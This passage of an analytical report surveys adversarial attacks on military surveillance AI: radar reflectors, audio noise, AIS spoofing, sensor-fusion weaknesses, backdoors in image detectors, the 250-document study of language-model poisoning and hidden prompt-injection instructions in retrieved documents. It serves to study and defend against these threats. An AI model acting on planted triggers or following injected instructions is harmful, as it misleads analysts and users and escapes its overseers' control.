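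Lemeire and colleagues searched for better positions with a program that tried many layouts of four reflectors on and around a vehicle, combined the most successful ones and repeated the process. Unlike earlier researchers, they assumed that the attacker does not know the radar's viewing direction. The fooling rate, the share of images that a classifier labelled correctly without the reflectors and wrongly with them, averaged 69.1% with four reflectors and 82.2% with eight. Four reflectors in random positions, still covering every direction, fooled the classifier only 7.4% of the time, so the effect depends on computed positions and angles and not just on bright spots.

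This attack changes the vehicle's label but does not hide the vehicle. Each test image is a small crop with one vehicle near the middle, and the classifier only has to choose among ten types. If it mistakes a T-62 tank for a T-72, the attack counts as a success, although an analyst would still receive a report of a tank. Like RAND's detector before retraining, the classifiers had been trained on vehicles without reflectors. Because the MSTAR images do not record absolute brightness, the team had to assume how bright a reflector would look beside a vehicle.

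An attacker without access to the classifier had mixed results. Layouts computed for one model, AConvNet, fooled another, AlexNet, 76.9% of the time, more often than they fooled AConvNet itself. Layouts computed for the other models were generally less effective against models they were not designed for.

According to Lemeire and colleagues, no one has demonstrated any of these attacks on a working radar, although researchers commonly call them "physical adversarial attacks". In this literature, "physical" means that the simulated change is supposed to obey the physics of radar. *SAR-AE-SFP* (2024), for example, has "Real Physics domain" in its full title but reports simulation experiments on MSTAR vehicle types. Some designs would be impossible to build, because one earlier method can place reflectors in a vehicle's radar shadow, where no pulse would reach them.

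Lemeire and colleagues also argue that attacks on radar can be less subtle because people find the images hard to read. Zhang and colleagues agree that a layperson probably could not tell the MSTAR vehicles apart, but say that a trained analyst can. A bright speck beside a launcher therefore risks exposing the attack only if the defender has enough trained analysts to look at the image.

### Altered voices

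Intelligence agencies can use software to identify a speaker in an intercepted radio call and transcribe the speech. Zhang and colleagues tested a speaker-identification model on Mandarin recordings of 100 people. They compared an adversarial attack, which adds faint computed noise, with three crude ways of spoiling a recording.

| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
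| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Computed adversarial noise | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

The sampling rate is the number of times per second that a recorder measures the sound. Reducing it by 10% made identification much less accurate, although a human listener would not notice the difference. An opponent can do this without knowing anything about the software, and so has little reason to compute an attack that requires a copy of the model.

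However, the comparison is unfair to adversarial attacks, because the team tested speaker identification with an attack that targets transcription software, which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2018. Against transcription, the team could make it succeed every time. They altered a recording of the phrase "we plan on retreating" so that the software transcribed it as "continue forward", though it sounded the same to a listener. Another attack, FAKEBOB, targets speaker recognition and needs only the ability to query the model. Its developers reported success rates of 70% to 100% with sound played through the air, and 34% to 68% when they transferred the attack to other models. Zhang and colleagues note that such tests usually take place in a quiet room with the loudspeaker next to the microphone.

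They also sent clips over a small radio. The received sound had so much static that the software could not properly transcribe the altered clips or the originals. This counts against the adversarial attack, but it also shows that static alone can make the transcription software fail.

Crude methods are easier to counter. A defender can train the model on many sampling rates or convert every recording to the lowest one. In a statistical analysis of the recordings, clips altered by the three crude methods formed groups clearly separate from the clean clips, while the adversarial clips were much harder to distinguish. But a defender who notices static or a weak signal knows only that the software's answer is unreliable, and cannot tell whether an opponent is responsible, because ordinary radio faults also produce these effects.

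### False positions and ships that do not exist

Large ships broadcast their identity, position, speed and course through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). International rules require AIS on ships above 300 gross tons and on all passenger ships. Tracking software joins the messages into a path for each ship and can count events such as port calls.

A ship's AIS normally gets its position from satellite navigation, usually the American GPS. A jammer drowns out the satellites' signals and can leave the receiver without a position. A spoofer transmits counterfeit signals that are stronger than the real ones, so the receiver calculates a false position, which the AIS then broadcasts. A crew can also falsify its own AIS messages while its GPS works normally. The tracking software correctly processes the messages with false positions, and none of these three methods targets a machine-learning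 model.

In May 2025 the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea after GPS spoofing and stayed there for more than five weeks. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, found the same interference at that location in records from that January. They analysed AIS messages from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. Their software predicts each ship's next position, assuming it holds its speed and course. It flags a message that puts the ship on land, more than 5 kilometres from the prediction, or at a speed above 60 knots. An interference episode begins when at least 70% of the messages in a 30-minute window are flagged.

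The software then looks for places where many ships show such episodes together, because a spoofing transmitter affects every receiver in its area. It found 31 such places, and at least 22 had strong evidence of spoofing. One was the Strait of Hormuz, more than a year before the 2026 war with Iran.

These rules catch crude spoofing. If a spoofer makes an anchored ship appear to move away over open water at 15 knots, its reported position is wrong by 28 kilometres after an hour, but the ship has never appeared on land, jumped 5 kilometres or exceeded 60 knots. The 22 places therefore exclude any where spoofers kept the false movement plausible.

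Looser rules risk mistaking data faults for spoofing. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026), another detector that uses AIS messages, found recurrent patterns in the Baltic consistent with large-scale spoofing, but it also flagged events near Amsterdam, Stockholm and Fort Lauderdale that may be data faults. *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation* (2026) explains that a strange track from a single ship proves little, because two ships may be using the same identity number, or a sensor or the message link may have failed. Its method therefore also looks for similar anomalies on several vessels.

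In the 2026 war, false positions disrupted commercial tracking near Hormuz. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports that on 10 March ships off the United Arab Emirates appeared to sail in straight lines towards the strait. MarineTraffic, a tracking platform, judged the movements false because they did not match the ships' reported headings. The data company Kpler added checks to keep false strait crossings and port calls out of its figures. Al Jazeera's *مسارات وهمية للسفن نحو مضيق هرمز* ("Phantom ship tracks towards the Strait of Hormuz") reports that MarineTraffic uses both AI and human analysts for such work and compares AIS messages with satellite images.

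Estimates of how many ships are affected measure different things. Analysts quoted in The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf* counted at least 1,000 ships with navigation problems after 28 February. Pole Star Global's *The Strait of Hormuz Has Become a Digital Minefield*, a press release from a company that sells tracking services, reports suspicious positions for 231 of 3,396 ships, including a tanker apparently travelling at 102 knots. The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026) quotes an expert who told a British parliamentary hearing that jamming affected 970 ships a day in June.

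The interference was deliberate but may not have been aimed at ships. The Insider's analysts thought that the United Arab Emirates and Qatar might be responsible as well as Iran, and that jamming could complicate strikes with satellite-guided weapons. If the jamming was meant to defend against such strikes, the false ship tracks were a side effect.

A false track in November 2026 looks more like deception for its own sake. An Iranian supertanker called *Khat Shekan* ("Line Breaker") appeared on MarineTraffic and by 23 November seemed to have sailed past the American naval blockade. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) reports that the ship had no International Maritime Organization registration number and no earlier voyages, and that analysts doubted it existed. FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026) cites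 other outlets' reports that satellite images showed no vessel making those movements. Analysts suspected that Iran was sending a message, but nobody has shown who sent the signals.

Software that looks for the same anomaly on many ships would not catch a single invented tanker. The evidence that this one was invented came from ship registers, past voyages and images, all independent of the AIS signal. The ship also appeared on some platforms and not on others, including Kpler and Starboard. Two headquarters that bought data from different companies would have had different pictures of the blockade.

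### Matching reports to objects

The check on *Khat Shekan* is a simple case of sensor fusion. Before software can combine reports, it has to decide which of them concern the same object, a step called data association. Suppose that the map shows a launcher moving along a road and that a radar detects something nearby. The software predicts where the launcher should be, $\hat z$, and compares this with the detected position, $z$:

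$$d^2=(z-\hat z)^{\top}S^{-1}(z-\hat z).$$

The matrix $S$ describes how uncertain the prediction and the measurement are, so $d$ is the distance between them in units of expected error. If $d$ is small enough, the detection may belong to the launcher. Otherwise it may be another vehicle or a false alarm.

Sometimes a tracker can plausibly match new detections to earlier ones in two ways. Suppose a launcher and a lorry drive into a wood, and two vehicles come out, one going north and the other south. A simple tracker picks the likelier match and discards the alternative. A multi-hypothesis tracker keeps both and updates their probabilities as reports arrive. Suppose it starts with a 60% probability that the launcher went north, and a new image of the northern vehicle then shows features that are three times as likely on the lorry as on the launcher. The odds of north against south become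 $0.6\times1$ to $0.4\times3$, or 1 to 2, so the launcher now has a 67% probability of being the southern vehicle. A simple tracker that had chosen the northern match would still be following the northern vehicle, which is now probably the lorry.

Zhang and colleagues expect sensor fusion to defeat most of the attacks they tested, because each attack works on only one kind of sensor. A printed patch that fools a camera does not fool a radar or a radio receiver. An opponent who wants to hide a launcher from all three sensors needs three attacks that work at the same time.

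They warn, however, that simple fusion can fail, and give an example that involved no attacker. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle had a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. According to their reading of the official investigation, the software reclassified the woman at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the collision, each time discarding the record of her earlier movement. Whenever it classified her as "other", it treated her as stationary, so it did not predict in time that she would cross the vehicle's path. Investigators reported that Uber's later software, which keeps an object's past positions when its label changes, would have prevented the collision.

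Zhang and colleagues conclude that several sensors can fail together and that a majority vote would then fail too, since two of the three had not correctly detected the woman. But Uber's software did not use a majority vote. By their account, it seemed to rely on whichever sensor had just reported something. The crash is better evidence for their other recommendation, that software should keep track of an object even while the object's identity is uncertain. An attack that only changes a label, such as the one with radar reflectors, would do much less damage to such a system.

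### What a voting rule costs

An invented example shows how much the results depend on the rule for combining sensor reports. An opponent hides a launcher from three sensors. His patch fools the camera's detector with probability 0.9, and other measures suppress the radar detection and the radio intercept with probability 0.5 each. The three outcomes are independent. Where there is no launcher, each sensor raises a false alarm 1% of the time.

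If the software accepts any single report, it misses the launcher only when all three attacks succeed:

$$0.9\times0.5\times0.5=0.225 .$$

If it requires at least two reports, it misses the launcher whenever two or more attacks succeed:

$$0.225+\underbrace{0.9\times0.5\times0.5}_{\text{only radio reports}}+\underbrace{0.9\times0.5\times0.5}_{\text{only radar reports}}+\underbrace{0.1\times0.5\times0.5}_{\text{only camera reports}}=0.70 .$$

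The corresponding false-alarm rates are $1-0.99^3\approx 3\%$ and $3\times0.01^2\times0.99+0.01^3\approx0.03\%$.

| Rule | Launcher missed | False alarm at an empty place |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 90% | 1% |
| Radar alone | 50% | 1% |
| Any one report | 22.5% | about 3% |
| At least two reports | 70% | about 0.03% |

The majority vote misses the launcher more often than the radar alone would, because the fooled camera's report also counts. Accepting any single report makes the launcher much harder to hide, but across 10,000 empty places it produces about 300 false alarms instead of 3, and people have to check them.

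Accepting any single report also makes decoys easy. If an opponent sends a fake radio message that the defender is certain to intercept, software that accepts one report puts a launcher on the map every time. Software that requires two does so only if the camera or the radar raises a false alarm at the same place, which has a probability of $1-0.99^2\approx2\%$. The defender therefore has to decide whether it would be worse to miss a real launcher or to map a fake one.

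Sensors are also less independent than the example assumes. Suppose one measure, such as moving the launcher under cover and ordering radio silence, suppresses both the radar detection and the intercept half the time. The rule that accepts any report then misses the launcher with probability $0.9\times0.5=0.45$, twice as often as before. Satellite navigation is another shared weakness, because sensors that rely on it for time and position can all be wrong at once. A former head of UK Space Command told the parliamentary hearing covered by The National that 3,000 systems in an army brigade depend on space.

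A better system would weigh each report by how much it changes the probability that a launcher is there. In the example, a radar detection is 50 times as likely with a launcher present as without one ($0.5/0.01$), while a camera detection is only 10 times as likely ($0.1/0.01$). Silence counts too. The camera's silence means almost nothing, because the software would usually miss the launcher anyway ($0.9/0.99\approx0.91$), but silence from the radio receiver halves the odds ($0.5/0.99\approx0.51$). If the odds of a launcher at this place were 1 to 100 beforehand, a radar detection with the other two sensors silent changes them to

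$$\frac{1}{100}\times50\times0.91\times0.51\approx0.23,$$

a probability of about 19%. That is too low to act on, but high enough to send another sensor. If the radio receiver also reports something, the probability rises to about 96%. This calculation requires the defender to know how often each attack succeeds. If he still believes that the camera is reliable, he will take its silence as strong evidence that nothing is there.

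### Attacks on the combined picture

Fusion also gives an opponent something new to attack. In a 2020 essay in The Forge, Jacob Simpson describes a likely design in which one model processes each type of data and another combines the results, so an error at one stage carries into the next. He suggests, without testing the idea, that an opponent who knew which signs trigger a warning could stay just below the threshold. For example, an air force could keep its daily transport flights under the number the other side's software treats as preparation for an attack. The sensors would all record the flights correctly, but the software would give no warning.

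Calatrava, Tang and Closas (2026), in *Label Hijacking in Track Consensus-Based Distributed Multi-Target Tracking*, simulated an attack on the matching step. In their network, three sensors each follow objects in their own area and exchange tracks. Two tracks count as the same object if their average distance over a period is below a limit $c$:

$$\tilde d(t,u)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\min\{c,\;d(t_k,u_k)\}<c .$$

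Here $t_k$ and $u_k$ are the positions of the two tracks at time $k$. No term in the sum can exceed $c$, so the average falls below $c$ if the tracks are closer than $c$ at even one moment. The cap keeps occasional gaps and large errors from breaking a match, but it also means that a false track needs to come close to a real one only once to match it.

The attacker controls one sensor's communications and sends a false track that follows the launcher closely enough for the network to treat the two as one object. When the launcher passes through an area outside the coverage of the uncompromised sensors, the false track moves away and keeps the launcher's identity. The false track then merges with a lorry's, and the network assigns the launcher's identity to the lorry. When the launcher reappears, the network registers it as a new object. The map still shows both vehicles in the right places,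 but the commander is watching a lorry labelled as the launcher.

Radar operators know a similar trick, in which a jammer copies a target's echo and then gradually draws the radar away from the target. Calatrava and colleagues' version requires breaking into the network, which is much harder than putting up a reflector. It also works only where there is a gap in coverage and the sensors cannot check each other's reports. The attack exploits the rule for matching tracks, so retraining the detection models would not stop it.

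One possible defence is to estimate how far to trust each source. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (2025) tested such a system on sources that send their tracks to a central point. In one case study, the system detected an attack that used a compromised source to put false tracks into the combined picture. A network could also reject a track when its sender could not have seen the object. But neither that check nor a comparison with other sensors helps much where only the compromised sensor has coverage.

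## Corrupted training data and false open-source reports

Printed patches, reflectors and false tracks act on a system that is already in use. An opponent who can poison the training data beforehand may need only a trigger on the battlefield. Once the system is in use, an opponent can also publish false text and pictures for its language models to retrieve. This is a kind of evasion attack because it leaves the models unchanged, but writers on military AI often call it data poisoning too.

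### False labels

A model learns to recognise launchers from thousands of images that people have labelled. Training adjusts the model's internal settings $\theta$ to reduce the average error

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its label and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The training program has no other source of truth than the labels. If someone relabels a launcher as a lorry, the program penalises the model for recognising the launcher.

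False labels scattered at random do limited damage, because the correct ones outnumber them. An attacker can do more damage by concentrating them on one kind of image. Suppose a training set has 10,000 images of launchers, 200 of which show launchers in snow, and an attacker relabels 150 of those 200 as lorries. Only 1.5% of the launcher images are corrupted, but a model that can recognise snow will learn to label a launcher in snow as a lorry with about 75% probability. It will still work normally in summer and pass any test that uses only summer images.

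An attacker can also corrupt training data without changing any labels. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) used the MSTAR radar images of military vehicles, adding background noise that varied by vehicle type and leaving the vehicles themselves unchanged. A classifier trained on these images was right 99.86% of the time on test images with the same kind of noise, but only 82.18% of the time on the original test images. It had partly learned to recognise the background, which a test set from the same corrupted source would not have revealed.

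### A backdoor in overhead images

With a backdoor, the attacker chooses when the model fails. Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, built backdoors into models that sort overhead images into categories such as harbour, runway and storage tanks. They first took 30% of the training images and mixed a faint second picture, the trigger, into each one. To hide it, they split both pictures into coarse areas of light and colour and fine detail, and blended only the coarse part:

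$$x'_{\text{coarse}}=0.6\,x_{\text{coarse}}+0.4\,\tilde{x}_{\text{coarse}} .$$

Here $x$ is the original image and $\tilde x$ is the trigger. The original keeps all its sharp edges, so a person sees little difference. They then gave each altered image a false label by moving it one place down the list of $K$ categories:

$$S(y)=(y+1)\bmod K .$$

If the categories are numbered in the order the paper lists them, an image of aircraft with the trigger gets the label "baseball diamond", and an image of a harbour with the trigger gets the label "intersection".

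The victim then trains the model as usual on the whole set. The model must learn the real categories to reduce its error on the clean images, and to reduce its error on the altered ones, it must learn that the trigger shifts the answer. With enough capacity, it learns both. The victim's own training program creates the backdoor, so the attacker never has to alter the model directly.

The results below are for two common model designs and two public image sets. UC Merced supplied 1,050 training images and AID supplied 5,000.

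| Model and image set | Accuracy on clean images without poisoning | Accuracy on clean images after poisoning | Images with the trigger that the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, UC Merced | 95.7% | 93.8% | 88.8% |
| DenseNet121, UC Merced | 98.0% | 96.0% | 87.7% |
| ResNet18, AID | 94.7% | 93.6% | 97.6% |
| DenseNet121, AID | 94.9% | 95.0% | 98.1% |

In the last row, the poisoned model was slightly more accurate on clean images than the unpoisoned one, so a buyer who checked only accuracy would have no reason to reject it.

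The final column slightly overstates the backdoor's effect because it counts every wrong answer, including the few per cent that the model would have got wrong anyway. Dräger and colleagues also did not compare these figures with an unpoisoned model's results on the same altered images, and replacing 40% of an image's coarse content might cause errors in that model too.

A bigger obstacle to using this trigger in war is that it covers the whole picture, so somebody has to edit the image file after the satellite has recorded it. An earlier backdoor by Brewer and colleagues, the first on satellite images, used a plain white square of 25 by 25 pixels. Dräger and colleagues dismiss it as easy to detect, but it would be much easier to build. Each pixel in the UC Merced images covers 30 centimetres, so the square would be a white tarpaulin 7.5 metres wide. It has no fine pattern for the camera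 to blur, and that blurring was the main weakness of the printed patches.

In the same tests, the white square made ResNet18 misclassify 94% of the AID images but only 45% of the UC Merced ones, and the backdoor cut accuracy on clean UC Merced images by 12 points. The square was far less effective against models that label every pixel. One of these, PSPNet, mislabeled about 16% of pixels in images with the square, and some of those errors would have occurred without it. All of these triggers were digital. If an attacker used a real tarpaulin instead, white roofs and tents could also set off the backdoor by accident and reveal it.

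### Triggers for object detectors

Military imagery software has to find objects as well as classify scenes. *BadDet* (2022) describes four backdoors for object detectors: one makes the model report an object that is not there, two change the labels of real objects, and one makes the model miss a real object. Adding a false object was the easiest, because the model only has to memorise the trigger. A trigger 9 pixels wide in 10% of the training images had a success rate above 95%. To miss a real object, the model has to learn that the trigger overrides the object's visual features, and *BadDet* used a trigger 29 pixels wide in 20% of the images.

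Later tests suggest that such backdoors are less dependable. *BadDet+* (2026) tested existing methods on several detector designs, with the trigger at random positions. The older label-changing attack worked on only two designs, and only when more than half of the training data was poisoned. An attacker who could corrupt that much of a military training set would have little need for a hidden backdoor. But *BadDet+* also introduces a stronger attack, so its results don't show that detectors are safe.

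The trigger can also be an arrangement of ordinary objects. In *CIS-BA* (2025), it was a person holding an umbrella overhead. Against YOLOv3, the detector also used in the printed-patch tests, the attack's success rate rose with the share of poisoned images and levelled off once that share reached about 0.9%, with no loss of performance on clean images. A military version might be a launcher parked between two fuel lorries. An analyst would see nothing odd in that scene, and the opponent could set it up in minutes. Nobody has published a test of such a trigger on overhead images.

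Some backdoors disrupt surveillance without falsifying the picture. The survey *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) describes one that could end an observation mission by quickly using up the computing resources of a group of drones that share computing work.

### The 250-document study

Researchers can more easily study how much poisoned data an attacker needs with language models, because they can vary the model and the amount of text separately. A team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran the largest experiment of this kind (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

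Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random word fragments. The aim was a model that wrote normally until it saw the trigger and then produced gibberish. The team measured this by perplexity,

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big),$$

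where $p$ is the probability of each word fragment $w_i$ given the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 means that the text is as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely fragments at every step. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 word fragments, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

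The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model using a smaller set of examples. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely reduced the backdoor's success. This result may matter more to armed forces, because they would use fine-tuning to adapt a commercial model to their own reports.

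Press accounts have overstated these findings. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, writes that attackers need only post 250 documents online to compromise a model of any size. Souly and colleagues tested models only up to 13 billion parameters, and they put the documents directly into the training data. A developer might never collect a document posted online, or might filter it out. Breaking Defense's *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing*, an opinion piece by the analyst Mark Ginsberg, says that fully retraining the model is the only fix. But when Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German in response to a trigger, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

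They also didn't test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. Gibberish is a poor way to undermine situational awareness, because anyone who reads it knows the software has failed. An opponent would want the model to write a fluent summary that leaves out one battalion. The team leaves open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents.

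The results also do not carry over directly to the models that find vehicles in images. Dräger and colleagues poisoned 30% of the UC Merced training set, a far larger share than 0.00016%, but this was only 315 images. The tests on detectors varied the share of poisoned images within a training set of fixed size, so the number of poisoned images rose with the share, and we can't tell from these tests which mattered. If only the number matters, adding clean images would not protect a detector.

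Models that connect pictures with words may need even less poisoned data. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) cites a finding that 0.0001% of the data was enough for a backdoor. The figure probably comes from a 2021 paper by Nicholas Carlini and Andreas Terzis, in which poisoning three pictures in three million could change the label of one picture chosen in advance. Their backdoor, which worked on any picture with the trigger, needed about 0.01%, or 300 pictures.

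### Ways into the training data

An employee of a company that sells imagery to the defender, or an intruder on its network, could alter the archive, and a customer who receives a finished image cannot compare it with what the sensor recorded. Free data is easier to tamper with. According to earlier research that Souly and colleagues cite, an attacker might be able to manipulate up to 6.5% of the text of Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training set for language models. That is roughly 1,700 times the share of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data that 250 documents made up.

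An opponent could also corrupt training data through labelling, which developers often pay outside contractors to do. Souly and colleagues note that an opponent could infiltrate these firms, but that few people have studied how practical this is. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that the problem is worse for commercial models because nobody can trace all the people who labelled data or scored answers for them. Armed forces normally require records of who did this work for safety-critical equipment. A dishonest labeller could act much like the attacker in the snow example, without any computer skills.

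Developers also save money by starting from a model that somebody else has trained. *BadDet* includes an attack in which the victim downloads a poisoned detector and fine-tunes it on their own images. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) puts the backdoor in a vision encoder, the component that turns a picture into numbers for a language model to work with. Several products can share one encoder, and each inherits the backdoor. When the trigger appears, the language model describes something the attacker chose. The trigger is faint noise over the whole picture, so the attacker again needs access to the image file.

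Finally, armed forces retrain their models on images their sensors collect in the field, where an opponent can control what those images show. Suppose an opponent parks its launchers only on gravel for two years. Every image is genuine and every label is right, but the model may learn to look for gravel, much as the radar classifier learned to look for background noise. If the opponent then moves the launchers onto grass in a crisis, the model may miss them. Nobody has demonstrated this against a military system. It requires patience and discipline from a whole army, and the defender must have few other images of launchers.

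The risk grows if software labels the new images. If the model misses a launcher, the image enters the next training set labeled as an empty field, which makes later evasion attacks easier.

### False reports for language models to read

A language model that answers questions about current events usually first searches a collection of documents, which may include news sites and social media posts. Software copies the most relevant passages into the model's input, and the model bases its answer on them. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, lists social media, data brokers, satellites and military sensors among Maven's sources, and says the platform integrates Anthropic's Claude. Khlaaf and colleagues report that the defence contractor Primer advertised software that writes targeting reports from open sources.

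The simplest attack is to publish a false report many times. Suppose that one local news story makes it three times as likely that a launcher is in a certain village, and that the odds beforehand were 1 to 100. After one story, the probability is about 3%. If five websites carry the story and the software treats them as independent, the odds become

$$\frac{1}{100}\times 3^5=2.43,$$

or a probability of about 71%. If all five copied the same invented story, the correct answer is still 3% at most. Human analysts can make this mistake too, but an opponent with a language model can now write five versions that share no wording, so comparing the text will not expose the common origin.

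A document can also contain instructions. The model receives the user's question and the retrieved passages as one stream of text, and it can't reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. A report on road conditions could therefore include a hidden instruction to leave vehicles out of the model's summary. ExecutiveGov describes experiments in which hidden instructions made ChatGPT leak personal data from a Google Drive account and let attackers take over a smart home system. These were civilian products, but the same method could work through documents uploaded to Maven, and it requires far fewer resources than poisoning a training set. It also leaves evidence, because the document with the instruction stays in the collection.

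### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that has published millions of items. Few people seem to read the sites, so some researchers suspect they are meant for AI software rather than people.

The material's presence in training data is fairly well documented. According to Breaking Defense, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found Pravda text in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many AI developers use. A major open-weight model reproduced such content almost word for word when prompted. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, adds that the network has placed material in several language editions of Wikipedia. Ginsberg also credits the UK AI Security Institute with finding hostile content in the data behind widely used models,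 but the institute's researchers and their partners had made the 250 documents themselves.

It is less clear how much the network changes chatbots' answers. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. A study by Maxim Alyukov and colleagues, published later that year in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, found that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often to say that a claim was disputed. The chatbots referred to these sites mostly when answering narrow questions that reliable sources had barely covered.

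This second result is less reassuring for an intelligence agency than it sounds, because analysts often ask narrow questions about places that reliable journalists can't reach, such as which unit is in a certain village. An opponent could get his version into an answer by being the only one to have written about the village, without having to outweigh honest sources or influence anyone's training data.

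Hershkovitz points out that such answers are also hard to check because analysts and AI systems use many of the same references, including Wikipedia. If an opponent has changed a Wikipedia article, an analyst who looks it up will find that it agrees with the AI system's answer.

### Synthetic satellite images and the Iran war

Image generators can produce convincing satellite images. In 2021 Bo Zhao and colleagues made false satellite images of a neighbourhood in Tacoma, Washington, using features from Seattle and Beijing. Such fakes are hard to spot because few viewers know what a place looks like from the air, and the coarse resolution of many satellite images hides mistakes that would stand out in a photograph of a face.

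A forged image is hard to insert into the stream from a military satellite, because the forger would have to break into the link or the ground station. It can also enter through social media, a news site or a careless supplier. It then does harm mainly if software or a hurried analyst gives it the same weight as an image of known origin. A new image of the same place will usually show whether the first is genuine, but getting one may take longer than the decision allows.

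The published evidence on the 2026 war with Iran does not establish that false open-source reports misled military AI. Ginsberg writes that Tehran has used AI-generated content in disinformation campaigns for years, but he gives no example of a fabricated satellite image from the war and identifies no military software that accepted one as real. Fooling the public is much easier than changing a common operational picture, since an intelligence agency can check a fake against images from its own satellites.

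Ginsberg describes restrictions that made forgeries harder to check. The US government pressed satellite companies to limit what they published, and several complied, while Gulf states tightly controlled reporting on Iranian missile strikes. The governments had military reasons, but the restrictions left the public, and any software relying on open sources, with fewer genuine images to compare with a false one. He argues that such restrictions by friendly governments also affect what AI models learn about the region. The result may be as misleading as deliberate corruption, although no attacker is involved.

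### More data and more exposure

Sam Bresnick and Probasco, writing in Lawfare in November 2026, argue that these weaknesses follow from what makes decision-support software useful. The software generally works better with more data, so armed forces supplement the sources they fully control, such as their own sensors and intercepted signals, with commercial and open-source information that others produce. Each addition improves the picture but also gives an opponent another way to falsify it. Bresnick and Probasco give the example of a Chinese ship that was nearly boarded after an AI system misled analysts.

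The size of this effect depends on how the software combines its sources. If an opponent had an independent 1% chance of corrupting each of the 179 sources in US Central Command's Maven deployment, the chance that at least one was corrupt would be

$$1-0.99^{179}\approx 83\% .$$

The chance that most of them were corrupt would be almost zero. Probasco and Bresnick's argument is therefore strongest for systems that act on any single report, and for sources that only appear independent, like the five websites.

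Mixing sources also makes errors harder to trace. Once a summary combines an intercepted call with a social media post, a reader may trust all of it as much as the intercept. Recording where each statement came from would help. Keeping the sources apart would also help, but would lose some of the benefit of combining them.

Whether these vulnerabilities are new is disputed. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* argues that military AI creates no vulnerabilities that differ in kind from existing cyber risks, although the consequences may be greater. That argument fits an attacker who breaks into a database and changes its labels, but it fits less well when the attacker doesn't need to break in. Hershkovitz stresses that a poisoner can rely on the victim routinely collecting public data. A better firewall does not protect against a false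 web page or a launcher on gravel.

### No confirmed case in a fielded system

No government or independent investigator has publicly confirmed that anyone has poisoned an ISR system in military service. Hershkovitz calls data poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", but none of his four main cases involves a military ISR system. Users taught Microsoft's Tay chatbot to post abuse in 2016. Researchers showed in 2023 that they could manipulate Wikipedia and LAION, a public collection of images. A research team corrupted data for a model that predicts doses of the drug warfarin. The fourth case, the Pravda network, is the only one run for a state's benefit, and it targeted the public web. Ginsberg writes that it is unclear whether the Pentagon has encountered data poisoning in its own systems.

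The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none has occurred. A backdoor planted for a war that has not started would leave no incidents to investigate, and a military that found one would have good reasons to keep it secret. But there would also be no confirmed cases if nobody had ever attempted such an attack, and published experiments give little idea of how often a real attempt would succeed.

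### The case for poisoning an opponent's AI

Chinese military writing suggests some interest in attacking information, though not specifically training data. Jeffrey Engstrom's 2018 study for RAND describes a doctrine of "system destruction warfare", in which Chinese forces would disrupt the flow of information inside an opponent's military before trying to destroy its units. False data would suit that aim, but the doctrine mainly concerned networks and command posts. A 2024 study by Bresnick for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that Chinese defence experts considered their own military's data and cyber defences weak points in China's adoption of AI.

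Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues for data poisoning in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), published on the blog of the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point. The views are his own. He proposes that the United States corrupt the training data of Chinese and Russian military AI in peacetime so that, for example, their drones become more likely to misidentify American vehicles. He thinks the surest method would be a compromised engineer inside the opponent's programme, who could add small errors gradually or plant a backdoor.

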